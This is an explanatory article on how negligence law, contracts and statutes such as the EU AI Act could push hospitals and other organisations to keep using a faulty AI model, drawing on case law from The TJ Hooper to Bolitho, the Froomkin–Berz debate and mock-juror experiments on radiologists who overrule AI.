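# When legal duties to adopt AI could block pausing or withdrawing a model

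## What would it mean for a duty to use AI to block its withdrawal?

Hospitals, public agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) models for work that people used to do unaided, such as reading scans, screening applications or writing software. As this spreads, courts, regulators and government buyers may come to treat it as part of doing the job properly. An organisation that went without AI would then breach a duty to adopt, meaning a legal expectation under negligence law, a statute or a contract that it use AI for a task. Such a duty affects the decision to stop using a model as well as the decision to start, which matters because some faults come to light only after many people rely on the model.

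Suppose a hospital has run an AI model on every chest scan for three years. The radiologists now read far more scans a day than they used to, and they look first at the places the model marks as possible tumours. Then an internal audit finds that the model has been missing tumours in patients with scarred lungs since its last update. The medical director wants it turned off by the evening. The hospital's lawyers warn that a national guideline recommends the model, that the neighbouring hospitals all use it, and that a patient whose cancer goes unnoticed next month could sue, arguing that a reasonable hospital would have kept it running. Patients with scarred lungs could also sue if the hospital leaves it on.

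The lawyers would be raising a real concern, but the law is not yet settled. Physicians Practice (2026) quoted Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, as saying that AI could eventually redefine the standard of care, the conduct that negligence law requires of a reasonable professional in the circumstances. In Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*, Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, saw things moving the same way but added that "we are not quite there yet". Medical Economics (2025) described doctors who risk blame both for ignoring a tool that their peers use and for relying on it too heavily.

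### Ways to withdraw a model

Withdrawal means ending or suspending the use of a model, whoever decides it. The hospital has more choices than on and off:

- A pause stops the model for a time, with the intention of bringing it back.
- A restriction bars some users, uses or functions and leaves the rest running. The hospital could keep the model for most patients and have radiologists read the scans of scarred lungs without it.
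- A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one.
- A recall takes the model away from people who already use it. Either the maker begins it or a regulator orders it.
- Retirement ends the model's use for good.

The developer, the organisation that builds and supplies the model, has the widest choice of responses, provided that it still controls access. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists them: block particular users or admit only approved ones, cap the number of requests, filter outputs or remove features, prohibit high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. A developer can combine these, for instance by cutting off the general public while still serving an approved list of emergency services. Rolling back to an earlier version may not be an option, because if nobody knows whether the earlier versions share the fault, the developer may have to withdraw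 those too. None of these measures works for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot control copies on other people's machines.

A deployer, the organisation that uses a model in its work, can often just turn the model off. The University of Michigan did so in April 2020 with the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses had complained of too many alerts, and the university paused them three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later found a similar surge elsewhere, with the 24 hospitals together having 43% more alerts a day three weeks after their first COVID-19 case than three weeks before it, despite 35% fewer inpatients. Some health IT leaders, among them Hasan Ahmad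 of Parkview Health, now design a way to switch off an AI tool before they launch it, according to *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act will require deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. They must also tell the supplier and the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The duty is not yet in force. The amended *Article 26* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I.

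Governments can also act to have a model withdrawn. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the supplier of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 83* lets national authorities do the same to a high-risk system if the supplier fails to fix a paperwork problem, such as a missing safety marking or registration. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order the recall of a medical device under rules that CustomsMobile reproduces. That power covers an AI model only if it counts as a device, and a lot of software that advises doctors does not count as one.

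The legal terms in these notices can mislead readers. In Article 3 of the AI Act, "recall" includes disabling a system that deployers already have, while "withdrawal" means only keeping a system off the market. In the US, the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, defines a recall as a firm's removal *or correction* of a product that breaks the law, and FDA guidance counts an on-the-spot repair or modification as a correction. A software fix can therefore be a "recall" even if nobody stops using the product.

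### What a patient would have to prove

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. A claimant has to prove that each of four things is more likely than not: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused an injury, and the injury amounts to real damage.

If a hospital turned the model off and its radiologists missed a patient's tumour a month later, it would be clear that the hospital owed the patient reasonable care and that the spread of the cancer was damage. The parties to a negligence claim would argue about whether turning the model off breached that duty and whether the breach caused the damage.

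On breach, the question is whether the hospital fell below the standard of care. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that English courts do not hold people liable for a wrong choice as such, only for an unreasonable one. They weigh how likely the harm was, how serious it would be, how burdensome the precaution, and how useful the defendant's conduct. A duty to adopt would enter here: if competent hospitals all use the model, its absence starts to look like a breach. (Courts have more than one test for when going without a tool is negligent, and the tests do not always agree.)

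To prove causation, the patient must show that the model would probably have caught their tumour. This will be hard for someone with scarred lungs, because the hospital's own audit found that the model misses tumours in such lungs. Someone with clear lungs has a much better case. So most of the legal risk of a full shutdown comes from patients for whom the model still works, and the hospital would avoid much of that risk if it stopped using the model only for patients with scarred lungs.

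### Pressure from three directions

Negligence law is one source of pressure to keep a model running. Its standard is vague in advance, and a court decides what it required only after someone has been harmed.

Statutes and contracts create a different kind of pressure because they state the obligation in advance. A supply contract may require the model to be available for a minimum share of the time, or set a deadline for restoring service after a fault. O'Brien and colleagues worry that such terms could push a developer to put a dangerous model back into service, and they recommend exceptions for extraordinary cases. They also point out that a developer who has not reserved the right to withdraw a model takes a legal risk by withdrawing it. Legislation can also create pressure to stop, as the European duty to suspend does.

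A hospital can come to depend on a model even if no law requires it to use one. It may not have replaced two radiologists who left. Its younger radiologists may never have read a scan without the model's marks, and their unaided skill may have suffered, a loss known as deskilling. Such changes weaken the fallback, meaning the people, older system or rival model that takes over when a model is withdrawn. Buying a rival model is also slow. Berz notes that the National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps for bringing an AI tool into use and deems 20 of them legally necessary. When switching is so hard that users stay with a product despite better or safer options, the situation is called lock-in.

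O'Brien and colleagues expected dependence on AI models to deepen as more users adopt them and put them to more sensitive uses. They contrasted this with two early shutdowns, when Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because of fabricated answers. Hardly anyone had built anything on either model, so the shutdowns caused little disruption.

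Dependence on a model also increases the legal risk of withdrawing it. A hospital that has let its radiologists go, for example, has less to fall back on, so a shutdown would harm more patients and look less reasonable in court. A claimant might instead argue that the hospital was careless to let its fallback weaken.

### Forbidden, or only expensive?

A statute that required the hospital to run the model would block withdrawal by making it unlawful to switch the model off, however bad the audit, unless the statute had an exception. A court order to keep supplying the model would bind its developer in the same way.

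Negligence law mostly does not forbid withdrawing a model. A court that finds negligence awards money to the injured person, but does not ordinarily tell a hospital which software to run. The medical director may turn the model off tonight, though the hospital may have to pay damages three years later. Breach of contract usually leads to a payment too, at least in English and American courts. The prospect of a large enough payment can still have the same effect as a ban, especially on a hospital with thin reserves. A ban needs an exception in its text, whereas a financial risk calls for a limit on liability, insurance or a cheaper fallback.

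Whether a duty blocks withdrawal also depends on what it requires. If it requires a task, such as finding tumours on chest scans with reasonable skill, radiologists can meet it without AI, provided the hospital has enough of them. If it requires that some AI model be used on every scan, the hospital can no longer go back to radiologists alone, but it may replace a faulty model immediately if it has a rival ready. Only a duty to use one named model directly prevents the hospital from replacing that model.

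In practice these can overlap. If the hospital has too few radiologists and no rival product, it can meet a duty to find tumours only by using the model it distrusts. Rival products may also share the fault. O'Brien and colleagues raise the possibility that a danger found in one model is present in others of similar size or design across the industry.

Berz gives some reason to expect a duty to use one named model in medicine. In Berz's account, a duty to use AI arises only once regulators have approved a particular tool, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge it. After that, a doctor who doesn't use the tool has to explain why. But the explanations Berz would accept include the tool being unavailable, the patient falling outside what it was designed for, and evidence of systematic bias. So if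 the developer pulls the model, the hospital has an excuse for not using it, and only the ordinary duty to find tumours remains. Berz also holds that the law cannot require a doctor to use a device when using it would itself breach the standard of care. The lawyers and the medical director could disagree in good faith about whether the scarred-lung fault is bad enough to make using the model such a breach.

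### The decision as a comparison

For the hospital, stopping makes sense when

*harm from continuing + liability for continuing > harm from stopping + liability for stopping + cost of switching.*

The harm from continuing is all the harm patients would suffer with the model on. It depends on how often the fault causes errors, how serious they are, and how often a radiologist catches them. The harm from stopping is all the harm patients would suffer under the fallback. Radiologists miss tumours too, so a faulty model can still be safer than the fallback. The difference between the two harms is hard to measure. As Berz observes, a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the particular doctor handling the case, and hospitals rarely have the data to tell.

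Looking only at totals can also miss harm to a particular group. The model might reduce missed cancers overall while increasing them among people with scarred lungs, and Berz rejects sacrificing a few patients for the many. The form of withdrawal matters because a restriction could protect those patients while keeping the model available to everyone else.

If the hospital keeps using the model after the audit, it can be liable to patients whom the model fails, and it can no longer claim ignorance. If it stops, it can be liable to patients whom the fallback fails, and for any damages under its contracts. For society as a whole, most of this money is only transferred from one party to another, so it is no reason to stop or continue, but it is a very good reason for the hospital. If courts made the hospital pay accurately for both kinds of harm, liability would push it towards the option that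 injures fewer people.

A hospital could easily face more legal risk for switching a model off than for leaving it on, because a departure from a national guideline is simple to show in court, while a fault inside an opaque model is hard to trace to one patient's injury. The hospital might then keep using a dangerous model because patients harmed by it are less likely to win in court than patients harmed by its withdrawal. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose information within its control, which would partly correct this imbalance.

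The cost of switching covers new staff, retraining, a replacement product and its approvals. It depends on the form of withdrawal. A two-day pause may need only overtime, while retirement may need a new department. A pause also gives the hospital time to learn about these costs, since it knows very little about them on the evening of the audit and might learn a lot in a few days.

The comparison was about as easy as it could be at Michigan in 2020, because the alerts burdened nurses, who could still watch for sepsis themselves, and research had not shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes. But Wong and colleagues counted alerts and did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study cannot show whether the pause left any patient worse off.

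## When can failing to use AI count as negligence?

The hospital's lawyers feared that a court would find it careless to read chest scans without the model. Judges have ruled on similar complaints about other devices for about a century, and the best-known American ruling concerns radios on tugboats.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. With working receivers, the crews could have heard the weather warnings and sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater. In *The TJ Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand upheld the trial judge's finding that the tugs were unseaworthy without radios.

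Coastal tugs had no general custom of carrying radios, and some courts treated the lack of a custom as a complete defence. Hand disagreed, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to take up a useful device and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". But the case was easier than that principle suggests. A suitable radio was cheap and some tugs already carried one, so Hand did not have to condemn a practice that everyone followed.

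### Weighing the cost of a precaution

Fifteen years later Hand put the reasoning into algebra. A barge full of flour, the *Anna C*, had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, going without a precaution is negligent when

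*B < P × L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Many precautions only reduce a risk, and then *P* is the amount by which they reduce it.

The formula can require a hospital to use a model for one patient but not for another. Suppose running the model costs $10 a scan and following up its false alarms adds $30, so *B* is $40. If the model lowers the chance of a missed tumour by 1 in 2,000, and a missed tumour does $300,000 worth of harm, then *P × L* is $150, and a hospital that reads scans without the model is negligent. For patients with scarred lungs, the model might lower the chance of a miss by only 1 in 15,000. *P × L* is then $20, so it is reasonable not to use the model.

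A high purchase price does not necessarily make the burden high. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) gives the example of MRI scanners. Early scanners cost about $2 million plus $1 million to install, but so many patients shared each machine that the cost per patient was low. Failing to use one would now often be malpractice.

Berz points out that the Hand formula is not part of English law, though English judges weigh much the same things without the arithmetic. A hospital can estimate *P* without seeing inside the model by counting errors with and without it, but it needs enough cases from patients like the one in question. Berz is therefore only partly right to doubt that anyone can estimate *P* for an opaque model.

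### Why medicine is different

For most of the twentieth century, American courts did not hold doctors to the same standard as tug owners. A doctor could defend against a malpractice claim by showing that other doctors customarily did the same. Under the "locality rule", the comparison was with doctors in similar communities, so a rural practitioner did not have to keep up with a city teaching hospital. Froomkin and colleagues explain that doctors were also reluctant to testify that a peer's treatment was worse than was common locally.

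A rule based on custom protects a hospital that doesn't use AI as long as most other hospitals don't either, but counts against it once most of them have adopted AI.

In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington held in *Helling v. Carey* that ophthalmologists had to test patients under 40 for glaucoma, a disease that can destroy sight, whatever the profession's standards. Such testing was not routine, but the court reasoned that the pressure test was cheap and the damage severe. It borrowed Hand's language from the tugboat case. Many critics attacked the decision, and according to a legal history that Froomkin and colleagues quote, no other court followed it directly.

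They nevertheless regard *Helling* as a sign of what was coming, because states have been dropping their deference to medical custom since the 1970s. By 2009 almost half had adopted an objective standard of reasonable care. That count covers only the test courts apply, so it doesn't measure how often patients win against doctors who did what nearly all their colleagues do, as happened in *Helling*. But the choice of test seems to affect practice. Froomkin and colleagues cite research finding that when states replaced custom with a national standard of reasonableness, the rate at which their doctors adopted innovations moved towards the national average.

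Courts can also change their expectations quickly without defying custom, because custom changes too. In 1910 a Washington court heard testimony that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care", and declined to treat the failure to take one as automatic proof of negligence. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim. The automated defibrillator, which restarts a heart with an electric shock, took about a decade to go from the first clinical articles to the standard of care for first responders. A working group of the American Heart Association endorsed it in 1988, after studies showed that it saved lives.

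English judges still defer to doctors, within limits. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. Medical practice varied, and the doctors won because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they had done. *Bolitho v City and Hackney HA* (1997) concerned a child who died after a failure to insert a breathing tube. The defendant won again, but the House of Lords said that expert opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical basis and the experts have weighed the risks against the benefits.

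Under *Bolitho*, a patient can argue that the whole profession is out of date. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands* (1999), in which a court applied *Bolitho* to a failure to use available diagnostic technology. The chance of serious harm was small, but the harm would have been so grave that not referring the patient was illogical. A patient could make the same argument about a failure to use a cheap AI model that catches a rare but deadly tumour.

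American doctors have a defence that resembles *Bolam*. A doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession is not negligent just because the majority does otherwise. Froomkin and colleagues think this would not protect a minority that refused to adopt a demonstrably better technology. They may be too confident, because experts at trial are likely to disagree about whether the technology is demonstrably better.

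### From a better machine to fewer doctors

Law professors Froomkin and Kerr and computer scientist Pineau wrote the article that remains the fullest argument that malpractice law will force doctors to use AI. They start with a machine that is better than human doctors at one kind of diagnosis. By "better" they mean that it misses less disease, raises fewer false alarms, or both, by a statistically significant margin and without doing worse on either measure.

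In 2019 they thought such machines might arrive soon. The FDA had already authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without needing a clinician to interpret the image. In one study, a neural network had found 95% of melanomas, while dermatologists found 86.6%.

In states that apply the ordinary test of reasonable care, working without diagnostic AI becomes unreasonable as soon as the evidence clearly favors using it, unless it is very expensive. In states that still judge doctors by customary practice, the legal pressure comes later, after other doctors have adopted it. Froomkin and colleagues expect adoption to be quick, because a hospital can send its images to a distant computer without buying or housing new equipment. Insurers and hospital managers would then insist on it, after which a hospital that relied on human diagnosis alone would be taking a bigger legal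 risk than one that used AI.

At first, a doctor working with the machine might do better than either alone, since they make different mistakes, and the law would then require both. That requirement would last only until the machine alone did as well as the pair. Meanwhile, any doctor who overruled the machine would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk". Researchers have since tested this fear on mock jurors.

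A hospital that pays for an AI system and keeps all its radiologists saves nothing, so it employs fewer radiologists and gives each of them more results to check. Eventually they have time to catch only absurd errors. Medical students see no future in radiology and choose other specialties.

But the model still needs experts. If a manufacturer brings out a scanner with sharper images, a radiologist can probably read them straight away, whereas the model needs a new set of expert-labelled images. An older model can sometimes do the labelling. For skin cancer, a clinic could photograph each mole with the old and new cameras and attach the old model's diagnosis to the new picture. Doing the same with CT scans would expose a very large number of patients to a second dose of radiation.

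Checking becomes harder still if machines also choose the treatment, because every outcome in the records then follows from a machine's decision. If the machine consistently misreads some set of symptoms, no doctor will have tried anything else, and the records will not show that another treatment works better. A hospital in this position could not detect a fault that called for withdrawing the model, and it would have nobody to take over if it did.

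Froomkin and colleagues would therefore change the standard of care to require meaningful participation by human doctors. They admit this would be expensive, because hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the doctors. It would also keep doctors available as a fallback, which hospitals would otherwise have little financial reason to do.

The legal steps in this argument are better supported than the later ones, which the authors call speculative. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, but also report that in 2017–18 American radiology programmes drew their highest share of applicants since 2010. They concede that cost-cutting could shrink the specialty even without a legal duty, in which case changing malpractice law would slow the process without stopping it.

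### Why accuracy might not create a duty

Berz cites Froomkin and colleagues as the opposing view. Under Berz's framework of approval, endorsement and information, a better average score does not by itself create a duty to use AI.

One reason is that good test results may not carry over to a working hospital. Berz cites research in which models of a type widely used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries and performed badly when patients had abnormal vital signs. Regulatory approval does not remove this doubt. Doctors can trust a drug without knowing the details of its trials because they know the trials met clear standards of safety and effectiveness, but in Berz's view the approval marks on AI tools do not yet give that assurance.

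Berz also draws on the courts' reluctance to decide individual cases by statistics. In *XYZ Ltd v Schering Health Care Ltd* (2002), the court considered whether a statistical link between oral contraceptives and cardiovascular injury could prove that the pills had caused particular injuries. The comparison is weaker than Berz suggests, because that case was about causation, where a court has to decide what happened to a particular person. Breach depends on what a reasonable doctor would have done beforehand, when only probabilities are available.

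Berz's transparency requirement has two parts, one for the duty to use a tool and one for the duty to follow a particular result. Before a hospital adopts a tool, its doctors need to know what the tool is for, where its training data came from and where it performs poorly. Without this "pre-deployment transparency", they have no duty to use it. A duty to follow a particular result also requires that the doctor be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced it, for instance from a map of the areas of the scan that influenced it most. Berz calls this "post-deployment interpretability", and admits that such aids can overwhelm doctors instead of helping them.

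Berz's breast-screening example shows why a duty to use a test should not become a duty to follow its results. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but also flags 9% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, the test flags 9 of the 10 who have cancer and about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. So only 9 of the roughly 98 women with a positive result, about 9%, have cancer. The test is well worth using, but a doctor who treated every positive result as cancer would be wrong in about nine of every ten such cases.

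### The premise that divides them

Better trials would settle part of the disagreement. Froomkin and colleagues assume a machine that has been shown to be superior, while Berz doubts that current testing can show superiority.

Froomkin and colleagues accept that strong evidence of better results is enough to make a tool obligatory. Berz holds that someone with authority must first vouch for the tool and that doctors must be able to judge it. Suppose a large trial in ordinary hospitals found that an opaque model reduced missed tumours in every group of patients, but the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had not yet assessed it. On Froomkin and colleagues' reasoning, a hospital that could afford the model would be negligent not to use it. On Berz's, the hospital would not be negligent, because no institution had endorsed the model and doctors had no way to understand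 its limits.

Berz's demand for transparency would be hard to defend if a model had passed trials as good as a drug's, since Berz accepts that doctors may rely on drugs they do not fully understand. The demand for endorsement is easier to defend, because endorsement is how the defibrillator became standard and an individual doctor cannot be expected to evaluate every new model. Still, Berz allows that professional custom may replace formal endorsement once a tool's use is well established. Both accounts could well support a duty to use a model like the one in the chest-scan example, which a national guideline recommends and all the neighbouring hospitals use. They would differ most over a new model that few hospitals had tried.

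They also differ on how a duty might end when a flaw is discovered. Under Berz's account, a hospital could point out that the endorsing body had changed its mind, while under Froomkin and colleagues' account it might have to argue in court about what the evidence showed.

### The law in late 2026

In England, the clearest guidance comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it. The taskforce published a legal statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

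The taskforce concluded that a professional can be negligent under existing law for failing to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes one of the taskforce's examples, a radiologist who fails to use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and was available at a reasonable cost.

Hand would have looked at effectiveness and reasonable cost, but the taskforce did not adopt his formula. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce wrote that negligence would depend on any guidance from professional bodies and on expert evidence about what competent professionals do. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co likewise expects *Bolam* to remain central. Under that test, a radiologist who works without AI would not be negligent if a responsible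 body of radiologists supported that choice and their reasons stood up to logical scrutiny.

This gives Berz part of what the framework requires. Guidance matters a great deal, but the taskforce did not make it a precondition. It also thought that professionals who do not understand an AI tool well enough will struggle to show they used it with reasonable care. A hospital could therefore face criticism for using a poorly documented model as well as for not using it.

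The statement does not bind judges, although the taskforce says that English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. In the foreword, Vos called AI liability an area "where few cases have yet reached the courts". Neither Berz nor these commentaries cite a judgment against a professional for not using AI, and Berz writes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. In the United States, Gerke and Korinek also saw such a duty as still to come. For now, the hospital's lawyers would have to predict how courts would rule.

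Some endorsements of this kind exist, and Berz cites NICE's 2024 guidance on AI software that helps doctors make decisions about strokes. Courts tend to treat such guidance as strong evidence of good practice, so the first successful claim for failing to use AI may well involve a tool already covered by such guidance.

Even then, the patient would have to prove that the AI would have made a difference. Clyde & Co expect this to be difficult where nobody can reconstruct what the AI would have produced. Froomkin and colleagues also foresaw that a patient might need a perfect copy of the data the system would have relied on at the time. A hospital that has withdrawn a model may be easier to sue than one that never had it, because an expert could run the stored version on the patient's old scan and see whether it marked the tumour.

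Patients are also unlikely to be able to rely on product liability, which does not require proof of fault. According to Mills & Reeve, another law firm, the taskforce thinks most AI software falls outside the English product liability regime because that regime covers tangible goods. That leaves negligence as the main basis for a claim.

### Duties outside medicine

In one of the taskforce's other two examples, an auditor fails to use AI to look for anomalies and fraud in a business with so many similar transactions that people could not realistically review each one. In the other, a solicitor fails to tell a client that it may want to consider "some form of AI-assisted tool" for reviewing a large volume of documents.

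Both duties concern a capability rather than a particular product. The solicitor's duty is lighter because it is only a duty to give advice. If a document-review tool turned out to be unsafe, the solicitor could suggest another or explain to the client why none was good enough. The auditor would have more trouble, because no team of accountants could take over a review of every transaction in the way that radiologists can take over from a hospital's AI. If the auditor's tool failed, the firm would have to use a rival tool or check only a sample.

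A legislature can also require a function directly. Froomkin and colleagues describe how Robert Guthrie discovered a cheap test for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that doctors can treat best if they find it in infancy. American states passed laws requiring testing, and mass screening of newborns soon followed. If such a law requires only that babies be tested, a laboratory with a faulty test can switch to another, but it cannot stop testing while it looks for one. If the law names a particular test, the laboratory may have to wait for the legislature to amend the law before it can switch.

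## How do mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI or work without it?

Froomkin and colleagues warned that overruling a diagnostic machine would expose a doctor to a terrible malpractice risk. In the United States, the size of that risk depends mostly on juries, which usually decide whether a doctor met the standard of care. Few lawsuits over medical AI have reached a jury, so researchers have presented invented cases to mock jurors, members of the public who say how they would decide them.

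Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist. In the account given to 652 of them, the radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, which left the patient with irreversible damage, while the other 682 read about a missed lung cancer and a patient who died. Each person answered one yes-or-no question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Cheng and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

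The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of each story. One version had no AI in it. In the rest, an AI program had either missed the abnormality too or correctly flagged it, and some people also learned how often the program was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each:

| Version of the story | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
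|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported the 72.9% and 78.7% without the figures for no AI. This can make the AI's effect look larger than it was, because most participants sided with the patient even when the story had no AI in it. When the AI flagged the abnormality, the share siding with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer, and both increases were statistically significant. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the share did not differ significantly from the version without AI.

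Telling jurors about the AI's errors helped the radiologist more in one case than in the other. In the brain-bleed case, learning that half the AI's flags were false alarms eliminated the penalty for overruling it. In the cancer case, error information reduced the penalty by less than six points. Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), is that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and become more sympathetic to doctors once they hear that it makes mistakes.

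That explanation fits the false alarms better than it fits the 1% figure, which makes the AI look very good. People may instead have reasoned that if such a reliable program missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see. That would be reading too much into the number, because if only 1% of scans contained a bleed, a program that cleared every scan would also be wrong in 1% of its all-clears.

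### What the version without AI can show

Bernstein warns that missing something AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. But the experiment only covers cases where the radiologist missed an abnormality, and a good model prevents some of those misses. It also leaves out radiologists who correctly overrule the AI, since nobody sues them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a hospital is legally safer without the model.

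Suppose that radiologists working alone miss 100 lung cancers and every family sues. If the families win as often as the mock jurors sided with them, they win about 65 cases. Now suppose an AI model flags 60 of those cancers, and the radiologists accept 45 of the flags and overrule 15. The families win about 12 of the 15 cases in which the radiologists overruled the AI and 25 of the 40 in which the AI also missed the cancer, or about 37 in all. With these made-up numbers, AI would increase the families' wins only if radiologists overruled more than 50 of the 60 correct flags.

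But the figure of 65 may be too low for a hospital that has chosen to work without AI. Participants who read the no-AI version judged an ordinary missed diagnosis. They were never told that an AI program existed, that other hospitals used it or that it would have caught the cancer. A lawyer suing a hospital that had turned its model off would tell jurors about the model early in the case and repeatedly.

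### Reading the scan twice

The same group used the brain-bleed case again in a March 2026 study in *Nature Health*. The AI again flagged the bleed, and the radiologist again wrongly overruled it. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 mock jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient after the single reading, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did after the double reading. The second figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when no AI was used. Participants had first read a definition of the duty of care as the skill that radiologists ordinarily use. That definition is closer to the old test of medical custom than to Hand's weighing of costs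 and risks.

The radiologists in the chest-scan example look first at the places the model marks, which is the way of working that these mock jurors judged more harshly. Reading each scan unaided first would probably also keep them in practice for when the model is switched off. But it takes longer, and saving time is one of the main reasons to buy a model. The researchers did not test whether reading a scan twice, first without the AI and then with it, helps when both the radiologist and the AI miss the abnormality.

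Radiologists can also protect themselves by deferring to the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of disagreeing are too serious, and that patients then face anxiety and follow-up tests. If so, fear of juries could hide a model's faults, because fewer doctors would record that they thought it was wrong.

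### Accepting or rejecting advice on treatment

An earlier experiment, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), concerned treatment. In its scenario, a doctor consults the hospital's AI system about a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommends either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. In March 2020, a sample of Americans rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a new American sample in 2023.

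A doctor who rejected one dose gave the other, so the average ratings are easiest to compare by the dose the patient received:

| Dose given | AI's advice | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Give this dose | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Give the other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Give this dose | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Give the other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, doctors gained 1.22 points when the AI supported the dose they gave, whichever dose it was, and 0.68 points for giving the standard dose. By 2023, these effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29. The pattern held up, as Tacconelli and colleagues stress, but the benefit of AI support had fallen by about two-thirds. The two teams recruited through different survey panels, so differences between the respondents may explain some of the fall.

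Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient overall, but they too rated a colleague who rejected the AI's standard advice lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03), so laypeople's awe of machines doesn't fully explain the preference for following AI.

Together with Bernstein's results, this supports a milder version of what Froomkin and colleagues feared. Overruling an AI that turns out to be right makes a doctor look worse to mock jurors, but "terrible" is too strong. An explanation of the AI's errors or a second reading can undo much of the damage.

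### The missing experiment

In all these experiments, the AI was either running or absent from the story, and no scenario involved a doctor whose hospital had switched the model off because it was unsafe. Tobia and colleagues say their results do not apply to doctors who received no AI advice.

It is unclear how jurors would treat that doctor. They might be harsh because the hospital had an AI that could have caught the tumour and wasn't using it. Or they might respect the hospital for acting on a safety warning, and an audit would show them vividly that AI makes mistakes. Telling mock jurors about error rates made a large difference in the brain bleed case but a small one in the cancer case, so that finding doesn't settle the question.

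Bernstein's method could answer the question with a few new stories. In the first five, a radiologist misses a tumour in a patient with clear lungs:

- The story does not mention AI.
- The hospital never bought the model that its neighbours use.
- The hospital switched its model off a month earlier to save money.
- The hospital switched it off a month earlier because an audit found that it missed tumours in scarred lungs.
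- The hospital did the same after that audit, and an expert has since run the stored model on the patient's scan and found that it marks the tumour.
- The hospital left the model on after the audit, and both the model and the radiologist missed a tumour in a patient with scarred lungs.

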